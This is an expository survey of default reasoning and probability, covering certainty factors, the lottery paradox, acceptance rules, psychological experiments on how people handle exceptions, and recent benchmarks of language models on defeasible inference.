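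In *Default Reasoning as Likelihood Reasoning*, Rich (1983) proposed giving each default a certainty factor, a number from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). The idea came from MYCIN, a program that diagnosed infections. In Rich's examples, "most people can see" has a certainty factor of 0.99, "most Southerners are Democrats" has 0.8, and the definition "people are mammals" has 1. On this scale, Reiter and Criscuolo's contrast between prototypical and statistical facts becomes a difference of degree.

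Rich also argued that people who write rules without numbers still need a cut-off. She gave the rule "animals defend themselves by camouflage" a certainty factor of 0.4, and gave 0.9 to the same rule restricted to animals that match the colour of their habitat. Someone writing default rules would include only the restricted version, so they must have a cut-off in mind, but they rarely state it and may not apply it consistently.

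When two defaults conflict, Rich subtracts the weaker from the stronger. If "Quakers are pacifists" has 0.99 and "Republicans are not pacifists" has 0.8, then a Quaker Republican is a pacifist with certainty factor 0.19. This gives one answer where Reiter's logic gives two extensions, but subtraction is not a law of probability. Suppose that half of all people are pacifists, and that being a Quaker and being a Republican are independent both among pacifists and among non-pacifists. The odds of pacifism are 99 to 1 for Quakers and 1 to 4 for Republicans. Multiplying them gives odds of 99 to 4 for Quaker Republicans, a probability of about 0.96. But if Quakers who become Republicans usually do so because they have given up pacifism, the probability could be close to zero, so the two proportions alone do not determine it.

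Rich's treatment of specificity has a similar weakness. To make the rule about ostriches override the rule about birds, she requires every specific rule to have a higher certainty factor than any general rule it conflicts with. Suppose that 99 per cent of birds fly but 90 per cent of the birds in an animal hospital cannot. The hospital figure is the right one for a patient there, although 0.90 is lower than 0.99. Rich's constraint would require changing one of the numbers so that it no longer matches the facts.

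Peter Cheeseman considered both default logic and certainty factors unnecessary. His *In Defense of Probability* (1985) argued that reasoning under uncertainty requires only probability, which he defined as a measure of belief in a proposition given particular evidence. A single proof establishes a conclusion in logic, but finding a probability requires combining all the relevant evidence, and "most birds fly" is just one piece of it. Evidence that Tweety can't fly lowers the probability that Tweety flies without creating a contradiction.

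Cheeseman accepted that people can manage without numbers when they only have to choose the best of several options. However, the most probable option may be improbable. A doctor might rank five possible diseases correctly without knowing whether the top one has a probability of 0.9 or 0.3. That difference matters if the doctor could order another test instead of starting treatment.

### Ten conclusions at 0.95

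If each of ten birds flies with probability 0.95, independently of the others, the probability that all ten fly is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. A default reasoner still believes that all ten fly. With fourteen birds the probability falls to about 0.49, so the belief that all of them fly is more likely to be false than true. With a thousand birds the probability is about 5 in 10²³, but the reasoner believes that all of them fly as firmly as he believes that Tweety flies.

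Long chains of defaults carry the same risk. If each of ten steps is correct with probability 0.95 given that the earlier ones were, the whole chain is correct with probability 0.60. Adams and Pearl's interpretation of defaults avoids the problem only by letting exceptions become arbitrarily rare. If the proportion of exceptions is fixed, the conjunction of enough conclusions will be improbable.

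### What a mistake would cost

A host has bought a cake from a bakery where 95 per cent of the cakes contain no nuts. One guest merely dislikes nuts, and another has a severe allergy. Let G be what a guest gains from eating a nut-free cake and C what it costs that guest to eat one with nuts. If p is the probability that the cake is nut-free, serving it is worthwhile when pG > (1 − p)C, that is, when

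p > C/(C + G).

For the guest who dislikes nuts, C and G might be equal, so any probability above 0.5 is enough. For the guest with the allergy, C might be a thousand times G, and then the probability must exceed 0.999. If the probability that the cake is nut-free is 0.95, the host can reasonably assume that it is when he serves the first guest, but should not act on that assumption with the second.

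The default rule Cake : M NutFree / NutFree gives the host a plain belief that the cake contains no nuts. If he decides by his beliefs alone, he will serve it to both guests. He could add an exception for people with allergies, but then his belief about the cake's ingredients would depend on who was about to eat it. He could instead keep the belief and check the probability whenever a mistake would be serious, but the default rule does not supply that probability. Cheeseman complained that people often confuse the importance of a hypothesis with its probability, although a decision requires both.

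### A lottery with a thousand tickets

One could start from probabilities and use an acceptance rule to turn them into beliefs. The simplest rule is to believe every proposition whose probability is at least some threshold t, along with everything that follows logically from those propositions. Lin and Kelly (2012), in *Propositional Reasoning that Tracks Probabilistic Reasoning*, call this the Lockean rule, because John Locke proposed something like it.

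In 1961 the philosopher Henry Kyburg showed that believing every statement whose probability reaches a fixed threshold leads to contradiction. Suppose that a fair lottery has 1,000 tickets, that exactly one will win, and that the threshold is 0.99. The probability that ticket 1 loses is 0.999, so a reasoner believes that it will lose. He believes the same of every other ticket. It follows that no ticket wins, but he also knows that one does. A higher threshold doesn't help, because any threshold t below 1 produces a contradiction in a fair lottery with 1/(1 − t) or more tickets.

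The corresponding default theory avoids the contradiction. Let Wᵢ mean that ticket i wins. The only fact is that exactly one ticket wins, and there are 1,000 normal rules, one for each ticket:

: M¬Wᵢ / ¬Wᵢ.

The reasoner can apply any 999 of these rules. The facts then imply that the remaining ticket wins, which blocks the last rule. The theory therefore has 1,000 extensions, each with a different winner. A credulous reasoner picks one extension and so believes that a particular ticket will win, although its probability of winning is 0.001. A sceptical reasoner draws no conclusion about any ticket, because each one wins in some extension.

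Some defend the sceptical result because many people would hesitate to say that their ticket will lose, and do not throw it away before the draw. But the probability that it will lose, 0.999, is higher than that of most things people believe without hesitation, including that Tweety flies.

Kyburg instead kept the belief that each ticket will lose and gave up the principle that someone who believes A and believes B should also believe A ∧ B. Wheeler (2002), in *Statistical Defaults and Paraconsistency*, describes a similar version of default logic, in which a reasoner's conclusions can be jointly inconsistent without implying everything. This suits the author in the paradox of the preface, who believes each statement in his book but expects some to be wrong. If 300 independent statements each have a probability of 0.99, the probability that all of them are true is only about 0.05.

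The book and the lottery differ in one respect, however. If 999 tickets have lost, the last one is certain to win, but finding that 299 of the book's statements are true gives no reason to doubt the last. The philosopher John Pollock thought existing theories of defeasible reasoning, including his own, got some cases of this sort wrong, and in *Justification and Defeat* (1994) he proposed a revision that treats the book and the lottery differently.

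### When every kind of bird is an exception

Poole met the lottery problem in practice while using Theorist, his program for default reasoning. Suppose that every bird is a penguin, a hummingbird, a sandpiper or a canary. By default, birds fly, are of ordinary size and nest in trees. But penguins don't fly, hummingbirds aren't of ordinary size, and sandpipers don't nest in trees. A reasoner who knows only that Tweety is a bird assumes that all three defaults apply. Together these assumptions rule out every kind of bird except the canary, so the reasoner concludes that Tweety is a canary.

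Now suppose someone adds that birds are typically dull in colour but canaries are bright. Tweety can no longer be normal in every respect, and there are four extensions, one for each kind of bird. In one of them he is a penguin, so "Tweety flies" is no longer a sceptical consequence. Adding this fact about colour would not change the probability that a bird flies.

Poole proved that no system of default reasoning can meet all four requirements in the table. Suppose that birds have n properties by default, and that every bird lacks at least one of them. If we know only that Tweety is a bird, the first requirement commits us to concluding that he has each property, and the second that he has all of them. The fourth requirement forbids this conclusion because it contradicts the known fact that every bird lacks at least one of the properties.

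| Requirement | Systems that give it up |
|---|---|
| If "birds fly" is a default and we know only that Tweety is a bird, we conclude that he flies. | circumscription, sceptical default logic |
| If we conclude A and conclude B, we conclude A ∧ B. | many systems based on probability, credulous consequence |
| We may combine any defaults that do not directly conflict, and state facts with "or". | inheritance networks, the Adams and Pearl interpretation |
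| We conclude nothing that we know to be false. | none that Poole knew of |

Under the Adams and Pearl interpretation, the defaults in the proof are inconsistent with the facts. If each of n defaults fails for at most a fraction δ of birds, then at least a fraction 1 − nδ of birds are normal in every respect, which is more than zero when δ is small. Poole did not think this solved the problem, because the exceptions to "birds fly" are not vanishingly rare.

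The first requirement seems the hardest to give up, because the purpose of the default is to let us draw that conclusion. In *Limitations of Skeptical Default Reasoning*, Doerpmund (1997) found that Pollock's earlier theory also failed on the lottery, and concluded that defeasible reasoning is incompatible with sceptical consequence.

Poole's legal example shows that the difficulty does not depend on statistics. A court presumes each person innocent, but a crime has occurred, so somebody is guilty. A sceptical reasoner can no longer presume any given person innocent, even the judge, and can conclude only that the judge or Jack the Ripper is innocent. Courts avoid this by applying the presumption to one defendant at a time, without combining the results into a verdict on everyone.

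### Reasons to do without the numbers

Defenders of default rules can reply that the numbers are often unavailable. Twenty yes-or-no properties have 2²⁰ combinations, so a full probability distribution over them requires more than a million numbers. Cheeseman would supply the missing numbers by assuming independence or, more generally, maximum entropy. He regarded this as a neutral background whose failed predictions show that some information is missing. But a number obtained this way may depend more on the assumption than on the evidence, as the smoker's estimated risk of heart disease did.

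A single probability can also hide how strong the evidence is. In another of Cheeseman's examples, a black box prints decimal digits, and someone who has seen none of them assigns a probability of 0.1 to the next digit being a 7. After 10,000 digits, with each digit appearing 1,000 times in no noticeable order, the probability is still 0.1. The evidence has changed only how far the estimate is likely to move in future, which Cheeseman expresses with a second number, a standard deviation of about 0.003. He considers the second number necessary only if the person can gather more evidence.

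Another reply is that many defaults do not concern frequencies. Poole points out that if defaults are conventions of communication, the lottery problem cannot arise as long as everyone follows them, because anyone who describes Tweety will mention whatever is exceptional about him. Multiple extensions then indicate that someone has broken a convention, and the remedy is to correct the database. Poole describes checks that would detect a second extension and prompt the user to cancel a default. These checks are undecidable in general, so he would run them in the background.

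Cheeseman conceded that default logic is suitable when people want to avoid listing every negative fact. But a default has an error rate even if it is not a statement about frequencies, because the people who maintain a database make mistakes, and these accumulate too. If clerks forget to record an exception for one passenger in a thousand, independently each time, the probability that the default entries for 1,000 passengers are all correct is only 0.37. Errors also accumulate with autoepistemic rules. "If I had an older brother, I would know" is very reliable, but a man who reasons this way about a thousand possible facts will probably be wrong about some of them.

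Defenders can also argue that a reasoner with limited time needs settled beliefs. Jon Doyle, who had developed a nonmonotonic logic with McDermott, started his own theory from this idea. In *Some Theories of Reasoned Assumptions*, Doyle (1983) observed that an agent must act, and that time passes while it computes the answers it needs. It is often better to take a position and correct it later than to take none. Even Cheeseman recommended treating propositions that are "beyond reasonable doubt" as certain, because logic is usually easier to use than probability.

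This argument supports settled beliefs better than default logic, which is computationally harder than classical logic. In *Inference and Acceptance*, a later comment on Kyburg, Doyle himself suggested that reasoning with probabilities need not take more effort than reasoning with logic, especially with some nonmonotonic logics.

The last reply is that users of probability rely on defaults too. The figure of 0.60 for ten birds assumes that each flies or fails to fly independently of the others. But an oil spill might have soaked the whole flock, in which case all ten could be grounded together. Without the assumption of independence, the probability that all ten fly can be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.95. Someone also had to choose to take the figure of 0.95 from birds in general rather than from birds near oil spills. Cheeseman recommends assuming that two events are independent if there is no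 known causal connection between them. This is a default rule, though it isn't written as one, and a reasoner who learns of the oil spill has to withdraw the conclusion that the birds are independent.

### Defaults as statistical inference

If defaults and probabilities each depend on the other, it makes sense to try to combine them. Kyburg and Teng (2002), in *Evaluating Defaults*, wanted to keep outright conclusions, because a reasoner can use "Tweety flies" as a new fact in further reasoning. But they objected to the usual practice of adjusting default rules until they give the results people already wanted. They proposed an independent test modelled on statistics. A rule is δ-valid if, whatever evidence makes it applicable, its conclusion is false in at most a fraction δ of the relevant models of that evidence and the background knowledge.

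The test also shows which exceptions a rule needs, so whoever writes the rule no longer has to choose them by intuition. Suppose we know that between 85 and 95 per cent of birds fly. If all we know about red birds is that between 50 and 100 per cent of them fly, this range is vaguer than the general one but does not conflict with it, so we can apply the rule about birds to red birds. If we know that between 50 and 80 per cent of red birds fly, the ranges conflict, and we add "not red" to the rule's justifications.

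The risk of error can accumulate even when each rule is valid on its own, as each of the thousand rules about lottery tickets is at δ = 0.001. Kyburg and Teng therefore add sequential thresholding, in which the reasoner rechecks a rule's error rate before applying it, assuming that all earlier conclusions are true. Reiter's logic is the special case where any error rate below 1 is acceptable.

In the lottery with a limit of 0.01, the reasoner can reject the first ticket because its chance of winning is 1/1000. With 999 tickets left, the next has a chance of 1/999, and so on. He can reject 901 tickets before the chance of the next one, 1/99, is above the limit. He now believes that the winner is among the remaining 99 tickets, though the probability of this is only 0.099. Sequential thresholding prevents him from naming a winner, but it limits the risk of each step, not the total risk. To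 keep the total at 0.01, he would have to stop after ten tickets, and the choice of which ten to reject would be arbitrary.

### Beliefs that keep up with new evidence

Lin and Kelly pointed out that threshold rules also go wrong when new evidence arrives, even if the beliefs are initially consistent. In one of their examples, three tickets have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 of winning, and the threshold is 3/4. Tickets 2 and 3 each lose with probability 3/4, so the reasoner believes that both lose and therefore that ticket 1 wins. He then learns that ticket 3 has lost. The probability that ticket 1 wins rises to 2/3, but this is still below the threshold, and his other beliefs no longer imply that it wins. He gives up his belief that ticket 1 wins because he learned something he already believed. This violates cautious monotonicity, as default logic did in the example of the astronomer's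 doctorate.

Lin and Kelly wanted a rule for turning probabilities into beliefs, called an acceptance rule, that would let a reasoner forget the probabilities once he had formed his beliefs. When he learns new evidence E, he can either revise his existing beliefs or condition the probabilities on E and then form beliefs from them. A rule tracks conditioning if both methods always lead to the same beliefs.

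Lin and Kelly proved that no sensible rule of this sort can satisfy both Inclusion and Preservation, two standard principles of belief revision, when a question has three or more possible answers. Inclusion requires every new belief to follow from the old beliefs together with the new information. Preservation forbids giving up any belief when the new information is consistent with all the old beliefs.

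Preservation fails in a plausible case. Suppose at most one of two friends, Nogot and Havit, owns a Ford. For illustration, let the probabilities be 0.75 for Nogot, 0.15 for Havit and 0.10 for neither. A reasoner dismisses "neither" as too improbable to consider, so he believes that one of them owns a Ford. He then learns that Nogot does not. This is consistent with what he believed, but the high probability that Nogot owned one was his main reason for believing it. The probabilities become 0.6 for Havit and 0.4 for neither, so he should suspend judgement. Rational monotonicity, the controversial principle behind rational closure, would require him to keep his belief.

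Their own proposal combines an acceptance rule from Isaac Levi with a method of belief revision from Shoham. In a simple version, the reasoner rejects an answer if some other answer is more than t times as probable, and believes that the truth is among the remaining answers. Learning new facts eliminates some answers but leaves the odds between the others unchanged, so the rule tracks conditioning. With t = 6, it gives the results just described for the Ford. It also satisfies all the rules of System P.

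In the fair lottery no ticket is more probable than another, so the reasoner suspends judgement, like a sceptical user of default logic. Unequal lotteries are more troublesome. Suppose Ann holds ten of the thousand tickets and 990 other people hold one each. If the question is who will win, Ann is ten times as probable as anyone else. With t = 6, the reasoner rejects everyone else and believes that Ann will win, although her probability of winning is only 0.01. If the question is whether Ann will win, he believes that she will not. Lin and Kelly accept that beliefs depend on the question, but a person might have to answer both questions on the same day, and the two answers would contradict each other.

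The philosopher Hannes Leitgeb's stability theory rules out such improbable beliefs. It requires a reasoner's beliefs to follow from a proposition W such that

P(W|E) > 1/2 for every possible E consistent with W.

Unless W is certain, this means each world where W is true must be more probable than all the worlds where W is false combined. The beliefs are then consistent, closed under logic and always more probable than not. They also satisfy Preservation, so the theory cannot track conditioning in Lin and Kelly's sense.

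These advantages come with a drawback, which the flock of birds illustrates. If thirteen birds each fly with probability 0.95, independently, the probability that they all fly is 0.513. This is more than the combined probability of all the other possibilities, so the reasoner can believe that all thirteen fly. With fourteen birds, the probability is 0.488, and the strongest belief that meets the condition is that at least two of them fly. He can no longer believe of any particular bird that it flies, although he could if he considered that bird alone. *Stability and Scepticism in the Modelling of Doxastic States*, which compares the two theories, argues that Leitgeb's may be too sceptical for real life.

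### Defaults as decisions

None of these acceptance rules depends on how serious a mistake would be. Levi held that people should decide what to accept as they decide what to do, by comparing expected values. They should accept a hypothesis if that has a higher expected value, counting both truth and information, than suspending judgement or accepting something else. Kyburg and Teng note that this requires a specific question, a measure of how informative each answer is, and prior probabilities. They thought everyday default reasoning often did not need all of this.

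Doyle interpreted a default as a preference among states of mind. In certain circumstances, the reasoner prefers having an opinion on a question to having none, and prefers one particular opinion to the alternatives. The preference may rest on probability, but it may also rest on what is typical, safe or useful. On this reading, the rules about Quakers and Republicans are two preferences that the reasoner cannot satisfy together. He may satisfy either, unless he has a further preference about which to satisfy first.

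On this account, a default can be reasonable without being probable. A hunter should assume that a gun is loaded even if most guns in the house are not. Doyle also borrows the statistician John Tukey's distinction between deciding that something is so and deciding to act for the time being as if it were. The host can act as if the cake were nut-free when he serves one guest but not when he serves another, without changing his mind about the cake. But to choose these policies well, someone has to estimate the probabilities and consequences beforehand, at least roughly, and revise the policies when the estimates change.

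## How people and language models reason with defaults

Much of the appeal of nonmonotonic logics comes from how easily people cope with exceptions. Pelletier and Elio noted in *What Should Default Reasoning Be, by Default* (1997) that artificial intelligence researchers cited this skill to justify their theories but used no evidence about it. In 1989 Lifschitz published 25 benchmark problems with the answers that researchers generally accepted. Future theories were supposed to give the same answers, but nobody had checked whether ordinary people did.

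### A known exception

In the simplest benchmark problem, blocks A and B are heavy, heavy blocks are normally on the table, and A is not on the table. The accepted answer is that B is. Default logic agrees, because the instance of the rule for B concerns only B:

Heavy(B) : M OnTable(B) / OnTable(B).

It should therefore make no difference where A is or how closely B resembles it.

In *Human Benchmarks on AI's Benchmark Problems*, Elio and Pelletier (1993) tested this prediction on 80 psychology students. They turned four of Lifschitz's problems into everyday stories. In one, electric drills are normally in the utility cabinet, but the Craftsman drill is on the workbench, and the question is where the Black & Decker drill is. Each student solved every problem twice, once with just the basic facts and once with extra facts about what the two objects had in common. Some students were told where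 the exception was, while others were told only that it was not in its usual place.

Overall, students applied the default in 58.5 per cent of their answers, but the rate varied widely between versions.

| Version | Applied the default | Followed the exception | Other answer | Can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| exception's place unknown, no extra similarities | 76% | 5% | 4.5% | 14% |
| exception's place unknown, extra similarities | 52.5% | 6% | 23% | 18.5% |
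| exception's place known, no extra similarities | 60.5% | 9% | 9% | 21.5% |
| exception's place known, extra similarities | 45% | 19.5% | 19% | 16.5% |

Every problem contained an exception, so the experiment cannot show whether an exception alone makes people less willing to apply a default. It does show that resemblance to the exception affected their answers, but some of the similarities were themselves reasons to doubt the default. In a story about contract bids, which are normally in the department head's office, both the exception and the bid in question had arrived two hours after the deadline, so a student could reasonably suppose that late bids go somewhere else.

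Elio and Pelletier (1996), in *On Reasoning with Default Rules and Exceptions*, tested the two kinds of similarity separately. They analysed answers from 69 students, 23 for each of three versions. In one story, medical journals are usually in the Health Sciences library, but *Cardiac News* is in a departmental reading room, and the students had to say where another medical journal, *Drug Developments*, was. One group was told nothing about what the two journals had in common. A second was told that both were Canadian monthlies with light-blue covers. A third was told that both were very expensive, that copies had gone missing, and that graduate students in medicine used them daily.

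Across all the stories, the first, second and third groups applied the default in 70, 54 and 45 per cent of their answers. Few students in the third group concluded that the second object was the exception. That answer rose only from 12 per cent in the first group to 19 per cent in the third, while "can't tell" rose from 7 to 21 per cent.

Default logic can represent an exception for expensive journals that people steal once someone has written it into the rule, but it does not explain how a reasoner could arrive at that exception after hearing about one journal. Elio and Pelletier suggested that people first explain why the known exception breaks the rule and then ask whether the explanation fits the new case. At least one probabilistic method, random worlds, does not capture this either. It would keep using the proportion for medical journals in general, just as observing a hundred flying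 birds did not change its estimate for other birds.

Another of the four problems had two defaults, that heavy blocks are normally on the table and that they are normally red. Block A is not on the table and block B is not red. The accepted answer is that A is red and B is on the table. On this problem, 44 per cent of the students' own conclusions followed the benchmark, compared with 60 to 62.5 per cent on the other three. Elio and Pelletier suggested that people expect a thing that is unusual in one way to be unusual in others. They said that no current theory allowed for this, but rational closure, which Lehmann and Magidor had published the year before, does. A heavy block that is not red is exceptional, so the reasoner concludes nothing about where it is, as with the hair of the short Swede. The drowning problem, usually considered a defect of rational closure, may therefore reflect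 something people do.

### Quakers, ostriches and bats

Elio and Pelletier also ran pilot studies on conflicting defaults. When they asked about Republican Quakers, half of the students drew no conclusion, and the other half split evenly between "hawk" and "pacifist". Elio and Pelletier took "can't tell" to be the preferred answer of every nonmonotonic theory, but Reiter's logic also lets a reasoner choose either extension. The result is expected if half of the students reasoned sceptically and half credulously, although guessing would produce the same even split.

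The students also concluded that Republican Quakers are politically active when told that hawks and pacifists both normally are. This is a sceptical consequence of the same doubtful kind as the one about strong views on military spending.

Another pilot problem used a familiar hierarchy in which animals normally do not fly, birds normally do, and ostriches do not. About 90 per cent of students concluded that birds other than ostriches fly. When the problem added that bats normally fly, the figure fell to 53 per cent, although the added rule does not affect the conclusion about birds in any of the logics.

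That result did not hold up well in 1996, when Elio and Pelletier gave 64 students problems with the same structure about other subjects, such as conifers with bitter or sweet sap. For natural kinds, 72 per cent gave the expected answer to the question about birds when the additional exception was absent, and 69 per cent did when it was present.

In the same experiment, 69 per cent of students gave the expected answer to the question about birds when the classes were ones that people create, such as medieval instruments. When the text also stated how many members the classes had, only 47 per cent did so without the additional exception and 41 per cent with it. For natural kinds, stating the sizes made no difference to the answers to this question. Elio and Pelletier suggested that people expect artificial classes to vary more, and that mentioning sizes may have reminded them of this. Unlike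 a default rule, a probability can reflect this expectation.

It is less clear whether people prefer the more specific of two conflicting rules when they know only the structure of the rules. The pilot studies suggested they do. However, *Psychological Evidence for Assumptions of Path-Based Inheritance Reasoning* found that people's answers supported at least limited chaining of defaults, but not the predictions about specificity or negative information. The penguin example cannot settle the question because people already know that penguins do not fly.

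### Do people follow System P?

In *Rationality in human nonmonotonic inference*, the psychologists Da Silva Neves, Bonnefon and Raufaste tested whether people follow System P, the set of rules that high probability and normality both support, with 88 first-year psychology students in Toulouse. Without being shown any arguments, the students marked on a line how possible it was, for example, that Simon A. is a vegetarian who enjoys bullfights, and how possible that he is a vegetarian who does not. A student who rated the second as more possible counted as accepting the default "vegetarians normally do not enjoy bullfights".

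The researchers then checked whether students who accepted a rule's premises also tended to accept its conclusion. For cautious monotonicity, the premises were that lawyers do not dye their hair red and that lawyers have large incomes, and the conclusion was that lawyers with large incomes do not dye their hair red. The researchers measured the association with a coefficient that is 0 for no association and 1 for a perfect one. Using the lowest value in each student's mark, they obtained 0.56 for And, 0.54 for Or, 0.31 for cautious monotonicity and 0.26 for right weakening, all statistically significant. They could not test left logical equivalence, because no student accepted both its premises and its conclusion.

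These results are weaker support for System P than they may appear. If a rule is valid, anyone who accepts its premises should accept its conclusion, but an association of 0.26 can occur even when many people do not. The students may also have judged each statement from what they knew about lawyers, without inferring one from another.

The evidence on rational monotonicity, which goes beyond System P, is unsettled. Da Silva Neves and colleagues found an association of 0.49, and the journal version of their study, *An empirical test for patterns of nonmonotonic inference*, also reports agreement. But a later review by Niki Pfeifer and Gernot Kleiter lists rational monotonicity among the principles that the journal version did not support.

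### Percentages and coherent answers

Pfeifer and Kleiter (2005) replaced "normally" with exact percentages so that everyone would interpret the premises in the same way. One problem in *Towards a Mental Probability Logic* describes a party of tourists, of whom 89 per cent speak German and 91 per cent speak French. Participants had to estimate the percentage who speak both, which must lie between 80 and 89. They could give a single figure or a range, and an answer counted as coherent if it lay entirely within these limits. Over fourteen such tasks, 64 per cent of the answers from 40 people were coherent.

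*Nonmonotonicity and Human Probabilistic Reasoning* (Pfeifer and Kleiter, 2007) reports four more experiments with a total of 154 people. Cut, one of the rules tested, derives A ⇒ C from A ⇒ B and A ∧ B ⇒ C. The table combines results from both papers.

| Rule | Participants | Coherent answers |
|---|---|---|
| And | 40 | 64% |
| Left logical equivalence | 20 | 95% |
| Right weakening | 20 | 87% |
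| Cut, first version | 20 | 55% |
| Cut, clearer version | 16 | 66% |
| Cautious monotonicity | 19 | 52% |

Pfeifer and Kleiter compared the rates for And, Cut and cautious monotonicity with one in six, the rate they would expect if answers fell equally into six categories. That rate is easy to exceed, because a person can answer every one of these problems coherently by repeating a number from the premises. The smaller of the two percentages is always a coherent answer for the tourists, and the percentage for C always is for Cut and cautious monotonicity. The lower limits that people gave are better evidence. In the fourteen tasks on cautious monotonicity, the average lower limit had a correlation of 0.92 with the correct one, though higher percentages in the premises would tend to raise both.

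The most revealing tasks were those in which the premises put no limits on the answer. In one, students were told that 91 per cent of the guests at a prom wear black suits, and had to estimate what percentage of the guests with glasses wear black suits. With no information about how many guests wear glasses, any answer from 0 to 100 per cent is possible. More than half of the 20 students gave a lower limit of 1 per cent or less, so they did not just apply the 91 per cent figure to the narrower group. Contraposition tasks gave similar results. Students were told that 93 per cent of red cars are on a parking lot, and had to estimate what percentage of the cars elsewhere are not red. Depending on the version, between 7 and 12 students out of 20 gave a range that covered nearly all values from 0 to 100 per cent.

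People responded differently to chaining problems. In one, 99 per cent of the skiers in a cable car wear blue suits, and 63 per cent of the blue-suited skiers in the whole resort are instructors. Nothing follows about how many skiers in the cable car are instructors, since they could all be tourists, yet most people gave fairly definite answers. Pfeifer and Kleiter had seen the same in an earlier version and suspected that people applied the second percentage only within the first group, which would make the problem an instance of Cut. They therefore mentioned the whole resort explicitly in this version, but people still gave definite answers.

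People may instead have assumed that skiers in the cable car are like other skiers in the resort. Maximum entropy inference uses the same assumption and gives about 63 per cent as the proportion of instructors. But it would also give 91 per cent as the proportion of guests with glasses who wear black suits, and most students did not rely on that figure. System P allows neither inference, while default logic would allow both if the percentages were treated as defaults. None of the three explains both results, but different students answered the two problems, and the groups were small.

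### Can people be wrong about defaults?

Pelletier and Elio hold that human practice sets the standard for default reasoning. They contrast it with deductive logic, where people's mistakes do not change which arguments are valid. With defaults, they argue, the conclusions people draw define the phenomenon that artificial agents should reproduce. If people take the reason for a known exception into account, a theory that ignores that reason is wrong.

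On the opposing view, these logics describe an ideal reasoner, as Moore said of autoepistemic logic, so a person who fails to notice one of their own beliefs is not a counterexample. Da Silva Neves and colleagues trace a similar argument to the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, who in 1981 adapted Noam Chomsky's distinction between linguistic competence and performance. Speakers make grammatical errors when they are tired or distracted, even though they know the grammar. Cohen argued that experiments on reasoning likewise measure only performance, and so cannot show that people are irrational.

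If this defence treats coherent answers as support for System P as a model of competence and incoherent ones as only lapses in performance, no experiment could count against the theory. Pfeifer and Kleiter partly avoided this problem by rewording the chaining task to test their explanation. When the answers did not change, they suggested that the conversational reading might have been too strong for the new wording to overcome, or that people had simplified a difficult problem.

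Human practice is difficult to use as the standard because people disagree. Half of the students reached a conclusion about Republican Quakers and half did not. People may also want machines to reason differently from themselves. Elio and Pelletier asked some of their 80 students what a robot should conclude. On the problem with two defaults, 27.5 per cent of these answers were "can't tell", compared with 15 per cent when students answered for themselves. On the simplest problem, however, students applied the default more often for the robot. A designer who wanted to copy human practice would have to choose which of these answers to copy.

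In *Applied Logic without Psychologism*, Wheeler rejects the ideal-reasoner view's assumption that logic supplies norms for reasoning as such. He values logic as a general language for representing things. On that view, a logic can be judged by whether it suits a given application, and data about people are relevant only if the application is to describe or predict them.

How much the experiments matter depends on what supports a given answer. The And rule provably loses only a limited amount of probability, and no survey can refute that. The benchmark answers, however, only recorded what researchers found intuitive. If students given the same information often have different intuitions, that is the same kind of evidence, and the students have no theory to defend.

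### Language models

Researchers have begun to give language models the same kinds of problem. In *Are LLMs Classical or Nonmonotonic Reasoners?*, Leidinger, van Rooij and Shutova (2024) tested seven models on generics, sentences such as "Birds fly" that state a generalisation without "all" or "most". The models' responses to exceptions such as "Penguins don't fly" partly resembled those of people. But their answers about a generic also changed when they were given a supporting example ("Owls fly") or an irrelevant fact ("Lions have manes"), though neither is a reason to doubt that birds fly, however that sentence is interpreted.

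A year later, a larger study by Kirkpatrick and Sterken, *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), tested 28 models on 20 patterns of defeasible inference. Several of the most advanced models handled many of the patterns well, but results varied widely with the model and the wording of the instructions. Most models either had trouble telling defeasible inferences from deductive ones or treated generics as universal statements, reading "Birds fly" as "All birds fly". Asking models to write out their reasoning first often made them less accurate. Among models that scored above 75 per cent without this instruction, accuracy fell by about 11 per cent on average.

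Both studies tested models that are now out of date. Newer models are much better at mathematics and formal reasoning, so the errors reported in 2024 and 2025 are a poor guide to what the best models of late 2026 get wrong. *ArgGYM* (2026) attributes recent progress partly to training on problems in mathematics, code and formal logic whose answers a computer can check, and notes that far fewer such problems have been available for defeasible reasoning. It provides a program that generates defeasible reasoning problems and checks the answers.

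A model can also leave the default reasoning to another program. In *LLMs as ASP Programmers*, Ishay and Lee (2026) had models translate problems from ordinary language into answer set programming. On nonmonotonic tasks, this worked much better than translating them into monotonic logics, because the models could write defaults and exceptions directly. Most of the improvement came from having the models repeatedly correct their own programs. The comparison shows that a nonmonotonic language is a convenient notation for such problems, whether or not people or models reason that way internally.

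A model's score on any of these tests measures how often it agrees with an answer key. Suppose a model answers "can't tell" when asked whether a Republican Quaker is a pacifist. This answer is correct under a key based on sceptical consequence but wrong under one that requires a single extension. Familiar examples, unlike ones about invented animals, test memory as well as reasoning, because a model that has read about penguins can answer correctly without using the rules in the question.

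A language model's agreement with a logic is not evidence that the logic is correct. Models learn from text that includes both people's everyday inferences and textbook discussions of Tweety, and their developers then reward some answers over others. If a program assigns those rewards by checking answers against a logic, the model will tend to agree with whichever logic the programmers chose.
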